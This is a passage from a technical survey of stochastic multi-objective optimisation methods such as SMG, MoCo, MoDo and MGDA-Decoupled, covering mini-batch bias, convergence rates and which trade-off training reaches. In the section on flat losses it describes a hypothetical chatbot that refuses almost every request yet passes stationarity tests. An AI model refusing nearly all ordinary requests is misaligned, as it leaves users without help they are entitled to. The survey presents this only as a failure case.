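The method then steps against λ̄₁ĝ₁ + … + λ̄ₘĝₘ. The constant a lies between 0 and 1. When it is close to 1, the blended weights barely depend on the current batch, so they are almost uncorrelated with its errors. The correction adds negligible computation and memory, since it needs only one batch per step and m stored numbers. *Safe and Balanced* (2024), which applies the same averaging to reinforcement learning with safety constraints, identifies the correlation between weights and gradients as the main reason uncorrected methods may fail to converge to a Pareto-optimal solution.

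The averaging multiplies the covariance part of the bias by 1 − a but leaves the part due to error in the mean weights unchanged. With a = 0.9 and the model held at θ = 1, the covariance part falls from 1/6 to 1/60 and the other part stays at 1/3, so the mean step vector is 0.35 instead of 0.5. If a were very close to 1, θ would drift to about 0.75, between SMG's ½ and exact MGDA's 1.

This correction is still useful because, if the weights don't depend on the current batch, the mean step is a weighted average of the *exact* gradients and can vanish only at a Pareto-stationary point. SMG's mean step doesn't have this property. But the corrected weights may differ from MGDA's, so a step can still raise one of the losses, even on average. The comparison in *Direction-oriented Multi-objective Learning* (Xiao, Ban and Ji, 2023) gives no limit on the distance between CR-MOGM's step and the common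 descent direction.

### Averaging the gradients

The method of Fernnado and colleagues, MoCo (multi-objective gradient with correction), averages the gradients instead. For each objective it keeps a running estimate yᵢ and moves it a fraction β of the way towards the latest mini-batch gradient:

yᵢ ← yᵢ − β(yᵢ − ĝᵢ)

A cap on the length of yᵢ prevents extreme values. With the estimates as the columns of a matrix Y, the weights and the model are updated by

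λ ← Π[λ − γ(YᵀY + ρI)λ] and θ ← θ − αYλ

The matrix YᵀY holds the inner products of the estimates, I is the identity matrix and Π replaces its input with the nearest set of valid weights. Each update moves the weights gradually, with step size γ, towards those that give the shortest average, so MoCo never has to solve for them exactly. The small constant ρ (not the separation measure above) slightly penalises uneven weights, which makes the best weights unique and Lipschitz continuous in the gradients.

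Averaging reduces the noise before it affects the weights. With β = 0.1 and the model fixed at θ = 1, the typical error in the second gradient falls from 1 to about 0.23. If the weights settle at the best values for each estimate, the bias falls from 0.5 to about 0.09. A smaller β reduces the bias further.

But the model changes during training. With β = 0.1, the estimate reflects gradients that are about ten steps old on average, so it is less noisy but lags behind the current gradients. The model therefore has to change slowly compared with the estimates, which is why Chen's analysis of a MoCo variant caps the ratio of α to β. MoCo also stores one vector per objective, each as large as the model. For ten objectives and a billion parameters, at four bytes per number, these vectors take up 40 gigabytes.

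On the small problem where SMG ended at dominated points, MoCo reached the Pareto front from every starting point. The evidence from larger tasks is less clear. In the Cityscapes test, a network had to label objects in street scenes and estimate their distance. Fernando and colleagues report that MoCo was on average 9.9% worse than networks trained separately for each task, while MGDA was 44.1% worse. However, they combined MoCo with a stronger network design and don't list MGDA among the methods that used it, so MoCo's bias correction may not explain the whole gap.

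A more direct test added MoCo's averaging to CAGrad, the method that searches near the average gradient, on ten simulated robot-arm tasks. The average success rate over five runs rose from 83% to 86%. The standard errors were 4.5 and 2.2 percentage points, so the difference could easily be chance.

### Removing the lag

MoCo+, a successor from 2024, reduces the lag by estimating how much each gradient has changed since the last step. Chen gives its rule as

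Y ← Ĝ(θ_new) + (1 − γ)(Y − Ĝ(θ_old))

where Ĝ(θ) is the matrix of mini-batch gradients at θ, and γ is now the averaging constant, between 0 and 1. Rearranging shows what the rule adds:

Y ← (1 − γ)[Y + Ĝ(θ_new) − Ĝ(θ_old)] + γĜ(θ_new)

The bracket brings the old estimate up to date with the model's latest move. The rest is the same averaging as in MoCo.

Both gradients in the bracket must come from the same mini-batch so that much of the noise cancels in their difference. In the running example it cancels completely, because the same +1 or −1 appears at both points, so the difference between the second loss's gradients is exactly 2(θ_new − θ_old). In a neural network, the noise cancels well only if each batch's gradient changes smoothly with the parameters and the steps are short. This technique, called recursive variance reduction, was developed for single losses. It roughly doubles the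 computation because it computes gradients at two points for every batch. Over T steps, MoCo+ evaluates 2T + 1 batches of gradients, compared with T + 1 for MoCo.

### Separate batches for the weights

Drawing independent batches also breaks the link between the weights and the noise. The weights should minimise ‖Gλ‖², whose slope is proportional to GᵀGλ, which multiplies gradients together. Using the same mini-batch estimate for both copies of G squares the noise. In the running example, the second gradient and its square are truly 0, but the sampled gradient is +1 or −1, so its square is always 1. If the two factors come from independent batches, their product is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so its mean is 0, the correct value.

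MoDo, short for multi-objective gradient with double sampling, relies on this fact. As the survey by Chen and colleagues describes it, the method updates the weights once per iteration, from two independent batches z₁ and z₂:

λ ← Π[λ − ηĜ(z₁)ᵀĜ(z₂)λ]

MoDo does not need MoCo's stored gradients or SMG's growing batches. Its correction is imperfect because the projection Π can reintroduce a small bias. When the right value for an objective weight is zero, noise can push the weight above zero but never below. A smaller step size η for the weights reduces this error, but they then take longer to adjust as the model changes.

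Xiao and colleagues developed a similar method at about the same time, SDMGrad (stochastic direction-oriented multi-objective gradient descent). It makes S updates to the weights before each step of the model, and every update uses two fresh batches ξ and ξ′:

w ← Π[w − ηĜ(ξ)ᵀ(Ĝ(ξ′)w + cĝ₀(ξ′))]

The method then draws another batch, ζ, and steps against Ĝ(ζ)w + cĝ₀(ζ). Since ζ was not used to choose w, its noise is independent of w.

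The vector g₀ is a target direction, such as the average gradient, and c sets how strongly the step leans towards it. With c = 0, the exact version of the rule is MGDA, and with a very large c it becomes gradient descent on a weighted sum. CAGrad also stays near a target direction, but its formula, unlike SDMGrad's, contains products and ratios of gradient lengths, which are hard to estimate without bias.

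Each SDMGrad step uses 2S + 1 batches, so it needs three even when S = 1. *Mirror descent method for stochastic multi-objective optimization* (Yang, Lv and colleagues, 2024) objects to this amount of computation, noting that one of SDMGrad's guarantees sets S to the square of the total number of training steps. A run of 1,000 steps would then need a million weight updates before each step. For problems with many objectives, Xiao and colleagues offer a version that reduces computation by calculating gradients for only a random sample of the objectives.

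Yang, Lv and colleagues avoid the squared noise in a different way. They return to the problem in which MGDA chooses a direction d and a set of weights together:

minimise over d, and maximise over λ: (Gλ) · d + ½‖d‖²

The gradients appear only once in this expression, so a single mini-batch estimates it correctly on average for any fixed d and λ. The method alternates small updates to d and λ, using one batch per update instead of two. It still needs several of these updates before it changes the model's parameters.

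### Switching to fixed weights

Huang and Chen's method, MoRe (multi-objective regularity-aware method), addresses the nearly identical gradients that make the direction so sensitive to noise. At each step it computes the separation ρ from the mini-batch. If ρ is at least a threshold μ, MoRe takes an ordinary SMG step. Otherwise, it uses weights chosen in advance, such as equal ones. Noise can't change these fixed weights, and the choice of weights matters little when two gradients nearly coincide, because every weighted average of them is nearly the same.

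With three or more objectives, the gradients can fail the test even when they are far apart. For example, ρ = 0 for any three gradients whose tips lie on one line. Fixed weights could then give a very different step from MGDA's. Huang and Chen's guarantee that each step stays close to the common descent direction covers only two objectives.

The switch reduces computation slightly, since MoRe skips the search for the shortest average whenever it uses fixed weights, but it does not replace larger batches. In the running example, the sampled gradients are 2 and either +1 or −1, so ρ is either 0.5 or 4.5. With a threshold below 0.5, MoRe takes the same steps as SMG and has the same bias of 0.5. With a threshold of 1 and equal weights, it steps against 1.5 when the second gradient is +1 and does not move when it is −1, which raises the bias to 0.75. The bias here comes from noise that reverses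 the sign of a gradient, not from gradients that nearly coincide. Huang and Chen's convergence result therefore uses batches that grow in proportion to the number of steps, as SMG's does.

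## How fast do these methods converge, and what does convergence guarantee?

A convergence proof bounds how far a model can be from Pareto-stationary after a given number of steps. Researchers can use these bounds to compare the corrections for mini-batch bias, which differ in batch size and computation. The bounds also provide the only general guarantee, a weak one, about where training ends.

### Measuring the distance from stationarity

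The stationarity measure is the squared length of the shortest weighted average of the exact gradients:

R(θ) = min over weights λ of ‖λ₁g₁ + … + λₘgₘ‖²

Unless R is zero, its square root is the fastest rate, per unit of distance, at which any single direction lowers all the losses. If R is 0.0001, for example, no direction lowers every loss by more than 0.01 per unit of distance, to first order. For the one-parameter losses θ² and (θ − 1)², R is 4 at θ = 2, 0.01 at θ = 1.05 and 0 everywhere from θ = 0 to θ = 1.

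Some papers give rates for R and others for √R. A rate of T^(−1/4) for √R corresponds to T^(−1/2) for R. The rates below omit constants and logarithmic factors and are for R unless otherwise stated.

With exact gradients, an MGDA step of size 1/L lowers every loss by at least R/(2L). If one of the losses starts 1 above its lowest possible value, its total decrease can't exceed 1, so R averages at most 2L/T over T steps. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, that bound is 0.002. The losses don't need to be convex.

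For mini-batches, the standard assumptions, in the form that Chen uses, are:

- **Smoothness.** The gradient of each loss changes by at most L times the distance moved, and no objective can fall without limit.
- **Unbiased gradients.** Each sampled gradient is right on average.
- **Bounded variance.** With a batch of b examples, the mean squared error of each gradient is at most v/b for some fixed v.

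The assumption that gradients change smoothly fails for networks built from piecewise-linear units, which are common, because their gradients jump. Sampled gradients are unbiased, as the proofs require, if training draws its examples uniformly at random with replacement. Many proofs also assume that the gradients or the losses stay below some fixed limit.

### Convex losses

Liu and Vicente proved that SMG's error after k steps shrinks like 1/√k if the losses are convex and like 1/k if they are strongly convex. The error is the difference between two weighted sums of the losses. For the first, they weight the losses at each step by MGDA's weights at that step and take the lowest expected sum so far. For the second, they weight the losses at a comparison model by an average of MGDA's weights over the whole run.

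As Liu and Vicente point out, the difference can be negative because the two sums use different weights. At θ = 0.25, the one-parameter losses are 0.0625 and 0.5625. Their weighted sum is 0.1875 with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and 0.3125 with equal weights, so comparing this model with itself could give a difference of −0.125.

Liu and Vicente obtain a clearer result by assuming that the weights converge and that, before they do, they already identify the final model well enough. For strongly convex losses, the expected squared distance between the model after k steps and a particular Pareto-optimal model then shrinks like 1/k. All of these results also assume that the weights are Lipschitz in the gradients, which does not hold in general.

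These rates match those of ordinary stochastic gradient descent per step, but they are slower per example because SMG's batches grow. In the strongly convex case, batch size grows in proportion to k², so k steps process a number of examples N proportional to k³, and the 1/k rate becomes N^(−1/3). In the convex case, batch size grows in proportion to k, so N is proportional to k², and the 1/√k rate becomes N^(−1/4). Ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a single loss uses batches of constant size and achieves N^(−1) in the strongly convex case and N^(−1/2) in the convex case.

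### Rates for neural network losses

Neural network losses aren't convex, so the proofs for them bound R instead. *Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning* (Chen, Fernando and colleagues, 2024) introduced MoDo and reanalysed SMG and MoCo. The table combines its results with those of two papers from July 2026, one by Chen and one by Huang and Chen. For CR-MOGM and the original versions of MoCo and MoCo+, the table gives the rates reported in these three papers. The last column shows whether there is also a proof that the average step approaches MGDA's.

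| Method | Batch size | Rate for R | Added assumptions | Step approaches MGDA's? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMG, 2024 analysis | Grows with t | T^(−1/4) | Bounded gradients | Yes |
| SMG, 2026 analysis | Grows with t | 1/T | None | Yes, if gradients are bounded |
| MoRe | Grows with t | 1/T | None | Yes, for two objectives with bounded gradients |
| CR-MOGM | Constant | T^(−1/2) | Bounded losses | Not shown |
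| MoCo, original, faster setting | Constant | T^(−1/2) | Bounded gradients and losses | Not shown |
| MoCo, original, slower setting | Constant | T^(−1/10) | Losses need not be bounded | Yes |
| MoCo with exact weights, 2026 | Constant | T^(−1/2) | None | Not shown |
| MoDo, faster setting | Constant | T^(−1/2) | Bounded gradients | Not shown |
| MoDo, slower setting | Constant | T^(−1/4) | Bounded gradients | Yes |
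| MoCo+ with exact weights, 2026 | Constant | T^(−2/3) | None | Not shown |

The two 2026 papers share an author, Lisha Chen, but list different rates for four of the methods. For MoDo, both figures are correct and belong to different step sizes. Let α be the step size for the model and η the step size for the weights. Chen, Fernando and colleagues prove these bounds, up to constants:

average R ≤ 1/(αT) + α + η

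average squared distance from MGDA's step ≤ 1/(ηT) + √(α/η) + η

Setting both step sizes, α and η, to T^(−1/2) gives the best rate for R, T^(−1/2), which Chen lists. But α/η is then 1, so the second bound never shrinks. The weights can keep up with the model only if they adjust faster than it moves. With α = T^(−3/4) and η = T^(−1/4), both bounds shrink like T^(−1/4), the rate that Huang and Chen list.

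MoCo's two rates differ for a similar reason. Chen's T^(−1/2) assumes bounded gradients and losses, while Huang and Chen's T^(−1/10) applies when the steps also approach MGDA's. For CR-MOGM, Chen lists T^(−1/4) and Huang and Chen list T^(−1/2). The 2024 paper has T^(−1/4) for √R, which corresponds to T^(−1/2) for R, so Chen's table probably gives the unsquared rate by mistake. For MoRe, Chen lists T^(−1/2), but Huang and Chen prove 1/T with growing batches and a constant step size.

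A fixed weighted sum also achieves T^(−1/2) with constant batches. MoDo with η = 0 keeps its weights fixed, and its bound for R still holds because any point where the gradient of the weighted sum vanishes is Pareto-stationary. Chen, Fernando and colleagues acknowledge that the weighted sum has this guarantee. Convergence to stationarity is therefore no reason to prefer a multi-gradient method. The theoretical advantage of multi-gradient methods is in the last column of the table, since a weighted sum is not designed to follow a common descent direction.

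### How the 2026 proof works

In Chen's proof for SMG, let p̂ be the shortest weighted average of the sampled gradients, eᵢ the error in gradient i, and E² the sum of the squared lengths of all m errors.

1. The sampled gradients satisfy MGDA's inequality, ĝᵢ · p̂ ≥ ‖p̂‖². The exact gradient is ĝᵢ − eᵢ, and eᵢ · p̂ is never more than ½‖eᵢ‖² + ½‖p̂‖², so

   gᵢ · p̂ ≥ ½‖p̂‖² − ½‖eᵢ‖²

2. Smoothness limits how much curvature can reduce the improvement. For a step size α of at most 1/(2L),

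   fᵢ(new) ≤ fᵢ(old) − (α/4)‖p̂‖² + (α/2)‖eᵢ‖²

3. The length of the shortest average changes by no more than the gradients do, so √R ≤ ‖p̂‖ + E. Squaring gives R ≤ 2‖p̂‖² + 2E², and therefore

   fᵢ(new) ≤ fᵢ(old) − (α/8)R + (α/2)‖eᵢ‖² + (α/4)E²

4. Adding this up over T steps and taking averages gives

   average R ≤ 8D/(αT) + (4 + 2m)v × average of 1/bₜ

Here bₜ is the batch size at step t, and D is how far the starting value of fᵢ is above its lowest possible value. If the batch size grows by one each step, the average of 1/bₜ is at most (1 + ln T)/T. Apart from the logarithm, both terms then shrink like 1/T, the same rate as with exact gradients.

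The 2024 proof compared SMG's direction with MGDA's at every step. The direction is only ½-Hölder continuous, so with batch size b, a gradient error of about 1/√b could become a direction error of about b^(−1/4). Chen's proof uses only the direction's length, which is Lipschitz, so the gradient error enters squared, as 1/b. For a batch of 10,000, b^(−1/4) is 0.1 and 1/b is 0.0001.

The new proof therefore doesn't show that SMG's steps resemble MGDA's, and this result doesn't require them to. In the earlier example, R stayed at zero while noise made SMG drift from θ = 1 to θ = ½, so no bound on R can reveal this kind of bias.

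Chen found the proof while preparing homework for a graduate course in spring 2026. Chen gave ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking Extended the problems and asked for solutions, expecting an argument from the literature. Instead, it proposed combining the inequality in step 1 with the Lipschitz length in step 3. Chen then checked, corrected and reorganised the argument.

An earlier homework problem may have given a hint, because it asked for a proof that the length is Lipschitz in the model's parameters. Chen also examined six student submissions, at least five of which used a language model. Two took the same route, and one of these, written with Gemini Pro, proved the 1/T rate in full. Another submission claimed T^(−1/2) by assuming that the direction itself is Lipschitz.

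### Counting examples instead of steps

Measuring convergence per step favours methods with growing batches, because their later steps process more examples. If the batch at step t has c·t examples, T steps process about cT²/2 examples in total. A rate of 1/T is therefore proportional to N^(−1/2), where N is the total number of examples processed.

MoCo achieves the same order with constant batch sizes, since the number of examples it uses is proportional to T. The original MoCo analysis needed bounded gradients and losses for this rate, but Chen's version, which solves for the weights exactly at each step, doesn't need these bounds. MoCo+ computes extra gradients, which double its computation but don't change the exponent, so it achieves N^(−2/3). These exponents match those for comparable methods on a single loss.

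| Analysis | Rate per step | Rate per example | Extra data to cut the bound tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMG, 2024 | T^(−1/4) | N^(−1/8) | 100 million times |
| SMG, 2026 | 1/T | N^(−1/2) | 100 times |
| MoCo, exact weights | T^(−1/2) | N^(−1/2) | 100 times |
| MoCo+, exact weights | T^(−2/3) | N^(−2/3) | 32 times |

Chen's bound also suggests that SMG doesn't need growing batches if the developer knows the length of the run in advance. For two objectives with L = v = D = 1 and α = ½, the bound on the average of R is 16/T + 8 × (average of 1/bₜ). Increasing the batch size by one each step from 1 to 1,000 processes 500,500 examples and gives a bound of 0.076. A constant batch of 500 for 1,001 steps processes the same number and gives 0.032. But a constant batch of 32 can't bring the bound below 0.25, no matter how long the run or how short the steps.

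These are worst-case bounds, and real runs may do much better. L, v and D are usually unknown for a neural network, so the bounds are more useful for comparing batch schedules than for predicting when to stop.

### The last model and new data

The nonconvex bounds above all apply to the average or lowest value of R over a run, not to the R of the last model, which is normally the one developers keep. An average of 0.01 over 1,000 steps would still allow the last model to have R = 10. Finding the model with the lowest R would require exact gradients at every step, which mini-batches are meant to avoid.

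Chen's version of SMG therefore returns a model from a random step. If the expected average of R is at most 0.01, the returned model has R below 0.1 with at least 90% probability. Huang and Chen's MoRe returns the last model, although their theorem bounds the lowest R of the run.

The guarantees also cover only the training set. On new data, √R can be larger, and Chen, Fernando and colleagues bound the expected difference. With n training examples and bounded gradients, their bound scales as √(T/n) for MoDo and MoCo, and as T/√n for SMG. The proof uses the fact that a model can't depend on an example that training never drew. MoDo draws two examples per step, so the chance that it has used any particular example after T steps is at most 2T/n. SMG's growing batches cover the training set sooner, which makes its bound worse.

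A longer run thus improves the bound on the training data but worsens the bound on the difference. For MoDo, the best compromise sets T proportional to n^(2/3), which gives a bound of n^(−1/6) for √R on new data, so halving the bound takes 64 times as much data. If the steps must also approach MGDA's, the bound is n^(−1/10), and halving it takes 1,024 times as much. The first rate matches the known bound for a single nonconvex loss, so the extra data is needed to follow the common descent direction.

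Chen, Fernando and colleagues tested this by training a small network to recognise handwritten digits. As the theory predicts, longer training lowered √R on the training data and widened the gap between its training and test values. But the three objectives were different ways of scoring the same predictions, so they conflicted little.

In *An Adaptive Projected-Gradient Algorithm for Sample-Average Approximations of Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization*, Li, Wang and Chen (2026) fix a sample and use its exact gradients at every step. As the sample grows, its gradients approach those of the whole population throughout any bounded region, so a model that is nearly stationary on the sample is also nearly stationary on the population, regardless of how long the run is. They also derive a bound for finite samples from a covering argument, which checks a grid of models dense enough to represent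 the region. Such bounds usually weaken as the number of parameters grows, which limits their value for large networks.

### One flat loss is enough

A model with R = 0 on the whole population may still be poor, because even a point where every loss is at a local maximum is Pareto-stationary.

Convexity rules out such cases but not all bad outcomes. Chen, Fernando and colleagues note that when the losses are convex, a stationary point is only guaranteed to be weakly Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other model is better on *every* objective. The earlier example of x = 0, y = 3 with the losses x² and y² is weakly Pareto-optimal because no other point improves on the first loss, although the second could still fall. If the losses are strongly convex, every stationary point is Pareto-optimal.

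The same problem can arise with a safety loss. All the weight in R can go to one objective, so R is never larger than the squared length of the shortest gradient. If one gradient is zero, R is zero, whatever the other losses are.

Suppose a chatbot refuses almost every request. Its harmlessness loss is close to zero, with a gradient of length 0.001, while its helpfulness loss is high, with a gradient of length 5. R is then at most 0.000001, so the model passes almost any test for stationarity. Yet a small step against the helpfulness gradient would lower the helpfulness loss quickly and raise the harmlessness loss at a rate of at most 0.001 per unit of distance.

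The DPO loss, −log σ(z), flattens in this way. The size of its slope is 0.5 at z = 0, where the model has no preference between the two answers, but only about 0.00005 at z = 10. A loss can also be flat where the model does badly. For example, the loss σ(−z) is close to its maximum of 1 at z = −10, where its slope is also about 0.00005 in size. R would again be close to zero, even though the model strongly prefers the harmful answers.

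The proof does limit how much any loss can rise. Adding up the inequality in step 2 shows that the expected final value of each loss exceeds its starting value by at most (α/2)v times the sum of 1/bₜ. This bound is 1.9 in the example with 1,000 growing batches, which would be a large increase for a loss that starts near zero, and 0.5 with the constant batch of 500. Neither bound guarantees that any loss will end below its starting value.

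R also depends on the units of the losses. Dividing one loss by 1,000 divides its gradient by 1,000 and can reduce R by a factor of up to a million, without changing the model or the set of Pareto-optimal points.

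## Which trade-off does the algorithm reach when nobody sets a preference?

Convergence proofs guarantee at most that a run approaches some Pareto-stationary point, and two conflicting losses usually have infinitely many of them. If the developer states no preference, the point the run approaches depends on the initial model, the units of the losses, mini-batch noise and the choice of optimiser.

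### The starting point

Suppose a model has one parameter x, a task loss of (x − 1)² and a safety loss of (x + 1)². The task loss is lowest at x = 1 and the safety loss at x = −1, and every x from −1 to 1 is Pareto-optimal.

At x = 3, the task gradient is 4 and the safety gradient is 8. Their shortest weighted average is 4, so MGDA puts all its weight on the task loss. With small steps and exact gradients, it keeps doing so until it stops at x = 1, where the task gradient is zero. From x = −3, MGDA puts all its weight on the safety loss and stops at −1. Between −1 and 1, the gradients have opposite signs, so MGDA does not move.

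The equally weighted average of the two losses is x² + 1, so gradient descent on it instead goes to x = 0 from any starting point.

| Start | MGDA stops at | Task and safety losses there | Equal weighted sum stops at | Task and safety losses there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 and 4 | 0 | 1 and 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 and 2.25 | 0 | 1 and 1 |
| −3 | −1 | 4 and 0 | 0 | 1 and 1 |

Every Pareto-optimal point is at least as good on both losses as the starting point x = 3, where the losses are 4 and 16. MGDA stops at the first one it reaches because moving any further would raise the task loss.

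Suppose the model has a second parameter y, and y² is added to both losses. The Pareto-optimal points then have y = 0 and x between −1 and 1. If training starts to one side of this front, with x in that range, MGDA leaves x unchanged and only brings y to zero. This is because objectives with positive weights all improve at the same rate. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also proves this equal-rate property. The safety loss minus the task loss is 4x here, and equal decreases in both losses don't change it, so a model that starts with a safety loss 2 higher than its task loss will finish with the same gap.

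Li and colleagues regard this as a defect, because an objective that is nearly optimal limits progress on those that still need work. Ye and Liu (2021), in *Pareto Navigation Gradient Descent*, say a key disadvantage of MGDA is that its endpoint depends in a complicated way on the starting point and other settings. But they also note that, from a suitable starting point, MGDA can reach the parts of a front that no weighted sum can find.

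Plain MGDA can produce several trade-offs only if it is run from several starting points, according to *Common pitfalls to avoid while using multiobjective optimization in machine learning* (2024). The paper did this for the logistic equation, a standard description of growth that levels off. Most random starting points led to points on the Pareto front, but some runs failed to converge and left the model at dominated points.

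### The units of the losses

Because MGDA gives more weight to shorter gradients, its step depends on the units of the losses. With a task gradient of (1, 0) and a safety gradient of (0, 1), both losses fall at a rate of 0.5. Multiplying the safety loss by ten cuts its weight from ½ to 1/101. In the original units, the safety loss then falls at a rate of about 0.10, while the task loss falls at about 0.99.

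In a weighted sum, multiplying the safety loss by ten is the same as multiplying its weight by ten, so training emphasizes safety more. In MGDA it has the opposite effect, so a developer used to weighted sums who scales up the safety loss to make a chatbot safer would get less progress on safety.

Objectives often have losses on very different scales. *Chebyshev Center-Based Direction Selection for Multi-Objective Optimization and Training PINNs* (2026) describes this as common in networks trained to satisfy physical equations, where the imbalance directly affects MGDA's direction. *Multi-Gradient Descent for Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* (2020) warns that one objective can completely dominate training, and divides each gradient by that objective's initial loss. This puts most losses on a scale from 0 to 1, but the correction stays fixed during training.

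### Two ways to rescale the gradients

Newer methods recompute the correction at every step. One divides each gradient by its length, so that all of them have length 1:

choose weights cᵢ to minimise ‖Σ cᵢ gᵢ/‖gᵢ‖‖, then step against Σ cᵢ gᵢ/‖gᵢ‖

With two objectives whose gradients are scaled to the same length, the weights are always equal, because the shortest weighted average of two vectors of equal length lies halfway between them. The units of the objectives then have no effect on the direction.

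Li and colleagues use a more general rule that divides each gradient gᵢ by ‖gᵢ‖ᵖ, where the developer chooses p. They prove that each objective with a positive weight then improves in proportion to ‖gᵢ‖ᵖ. If the task gradient is (1, 0) and the safety gradient is (0, 10), safety improves, in the original units, a tenth as fast as the task when p = 0, equally fast when p = 1 and ten times as fast when p = 2. They argue that larger gradients mark the objectives that most need improvement, but a gradient can also be large because of the units or because the loss is steep.

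The other method is MGDA-Decoupled, which Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-DECOUPLED*, designed for DPO training. It divides each gradient by the current loss when choosing the weights, but applies those weights to the original gradients:

choose weights cᵢ to minimise ‖Σ cᵢ gᵢ/fᵢ‖, then step against Σ cᵢ gᵢ

The ratio fᵢ/‖gᵢ‖ is a rough estimate of how far the model is from objective i's minimum, assuming the lowest possible loss is zero. An objective with a larger ratio gets more weight. In DPO training every loss starts at 0.69, so the first step is the same as MGDA's, and the two methods diverge only as the losses become different from each other.

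Scaling each gradient to unit length doesn't remove the dependence on the starting point. In the one-parameter example, both scaled gradients are +1 above x = 1, and they are −1 and +1 between −1 and 1, so a run from x = 3 still stops at 1.

The decoupled rule removes it in this example, but only because the rule can move along the front. When two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the weights that cancel g₁/f₁ against g₂/f₂ also cancel g₁ against g₂ only if the two losses are equal. The run therefore continues until they are, which in effect builds in a preference for equal losses. Runs from x = 3 and x = 0.9 both end at x = 0, where both losses are 1. For the run from x = 0.9, this raises the task loss from 0.01 to 1.

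Vári-Kakas and colleagues say their method finds a shared descent direction, but the formula doesn't guarantee one even where such a direction exists. Suppose the losses are 1 and 10 and their gradients are (1, 0) and (−8, 6). Dividing each gradient by its loss gives two vectors of length 1, so the weights are equal. The step is then in the direction (3.5, −3), which raises the first loss at a rate of 3.5.

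In the two-parameter example, each method starts at x = 0 and y = 1 and takes small exact steps. With the original losses, all four methods finish at x = 0 with both losses equal to 1. The next table shows where they finish if the developer multiplies the safety loss by ten, with both losses converted back to their original units.

| Method | Final x | Task loss | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGDA | 0.36 | 0.41 | 1.84 |
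| Unit-length gradients | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| MGDA-Decoupled | −0.52 | 2.31 | 0.23 |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | −0.82 | 3.31 | 0.03 |

Changing an objective's units shifts MGDA-Decoupled's trade-off in the same direction as a weighted sum's, because the method's weights don't depend on the units but the gradients they multiply do.

The number of losses also matters. Vári-Kakas and colleagues illustrate this with four objectives that agree and a fifth, such as harmlessness, that conflicts with them. Suppose four gradients are (1, 0) and the fifth is (−0.6, 0.8). A step against their equal average, (0.68, 0.16), raises the fifth loss at a rate of 0.28. MGDA steps against (0.2, 0.4) and lowers all five losses at a rate of 0.2. Copies of a gradient add nothing to the convex hull, so splitting helpfulness into four losses with identical gradients doesn't change MGDA's step, but it quadruples the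 influence of helpfulness on an equally weighted sum.

### A test where one method stalls

Vári-Kakas and colleagues compared the rules on a problem with two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂:

- first loss: θ₁² + (θ₂ − 1)²
- second loss: 20 [exp((θ₁² + θ₂² − 1)²) − 1]

The first loss is a bowl. The second is a steep valley whose floor is the circle of radius 1 around the origin. Both are zero at (0, 1), so a single model minimises both. Every run started at (0.8, −0.2), where the losses are nearly equal (2.08 and 2.16) but the second gradient is about eight times as long as the first. The runs used Adam, a common optimiser that adjusts each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradient.

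| Rule | Steps to come within 0.01 of the optimum |
|---|---|
| MGDA-Decoupled | 265 |
| Unit-length gradients | 319 |
| More weight on the larger loss | 823 |
| Uniform weights | 1,201 |
| Standard MGDA | Stalled |

With uniform weights, the steep second loss dominates. Training goes straight to the circle and then moves slowly along it towards the optimum. Standard MGDA also reaches the circle but can't move along it, because the second gradient is zero there. It can therefore stop at a point such as (1, 0), where the first loss is still 2.

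The stall begins before the run reaches the circle. Just inside it, where θ₂ = 0 and θ₁² = 0.999, MGDA puts 98% of its weight on the nearly minimized second loss. The combined gradient has a length of only 0.06, although the first loss's gradient has a length of 2.8.

MGDA-Decoupled avoids the stall because, near the circle, the second loss shrinks faster than its gradient. At the same point, dividing each gradient by its loss gives a length of 1.4 for the first and about 4,000 for the second, so nearly all the weight goes to the first loss. This works only because the second loss falls to zero at the circle. If its minimum were 1, the divided gradient would vanish there and the stall would return. Real losses often have a minimum above zero, for instance when raters disagree about which answer is better.

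Adam probably contributed to the stall. From this start, exact MGDA with very small steps would reach the shared optimum. Its equal-rate property would keep the first loss slightly below the second for most of the run, so the second could not reach zero while the first was still high. MGDA's initial direction changes θ₂ about three times as fast as θ₁, but Adam's first step changes both by 0.005. Equal changes from (0.8, −0.2) lead to the circle at (1, 0), far from the optimum.

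Both losses share an optimum, so the test compares the rules' speed and reliability but can't show which trade-off each would reach. It also covers only one starting point on one problem. For a case with real trade-offs, Vári-Kakas and colleagues point to a small language model on which the unit-length and decoupled rules each did better on different objectives. They call such differences "inherent to the algorithms".

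### Noise and the final weights

The bias from mini-batch noise also moves the endpoint. In the one-parameter example, suppose each mini-batch adds +1 or −1 to each gradient, independently and with equal probability. An SMG run from x = 3 then drifts past 1 and ends at 0.5, and a run from −3 ends at −0.5. A run that starts between −0.5 and 0.5 stays where it is. Noise brings the endpoints closer together in this example, but they still depend on where the run starts.

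Unequal noise favours the objective with the more accurate gradient. Suppose the task gradient is exact and the safety gradient is off by +3 or −3. A run from x = −3 would stop at −1 without this noise, with a safety loss of 0. The noise makes it continue to 0.5, where the safety loss is 2.25 and the task loss is 0.25. So if scarce safety examples make the safety gradient noisier, SMG can sacrifice safety for task performance without anyone choosing that trade-off.

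The noise also varies from run to run. Liu and Vicente observe that repeated SMG runs from the same starting point end at different places, and they use this variation to help map the front.

Once a run has converged, the weights on its objectives show which trade-off it reached. In the one-parameter example, if exact MGDA starts at x = 0.4, it stays there with weights of 0.7 on the task and 0.3 on safety. A weighted sum with those weights has its minimum at x = 0.4, so the developer could have reached the same model by ordinary gradient descent on that sum. But as Liu and Vicente explain, these limiting weights are defined only at convergence.

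## How can a user choose the trade-off?

A developer can choose a trade-off after training by computing many models along the Pareto front, comparing how much each gives up on one objective to gain on another, and picking one. Alternatively, the developer can give the algorithm a preference before training. This needs only one run, but the developer must state the preference without knowing what is achievable, and the same preference values mean different things in different algorithms.

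### Computing the front first

One SMG run produces one model. Liu and Vicente extended it to a method called Pareto-front SMG, which keeps a list of models and improves the whole list in rounds. Each round has three parts:

1. Add slightly altered copies of the models on the list.
2. Run a few SMG steps from each model, more than once because mini-batch noise varies the result, and add the new models to the list.
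3. Delete every model that another model beats on all objectives.

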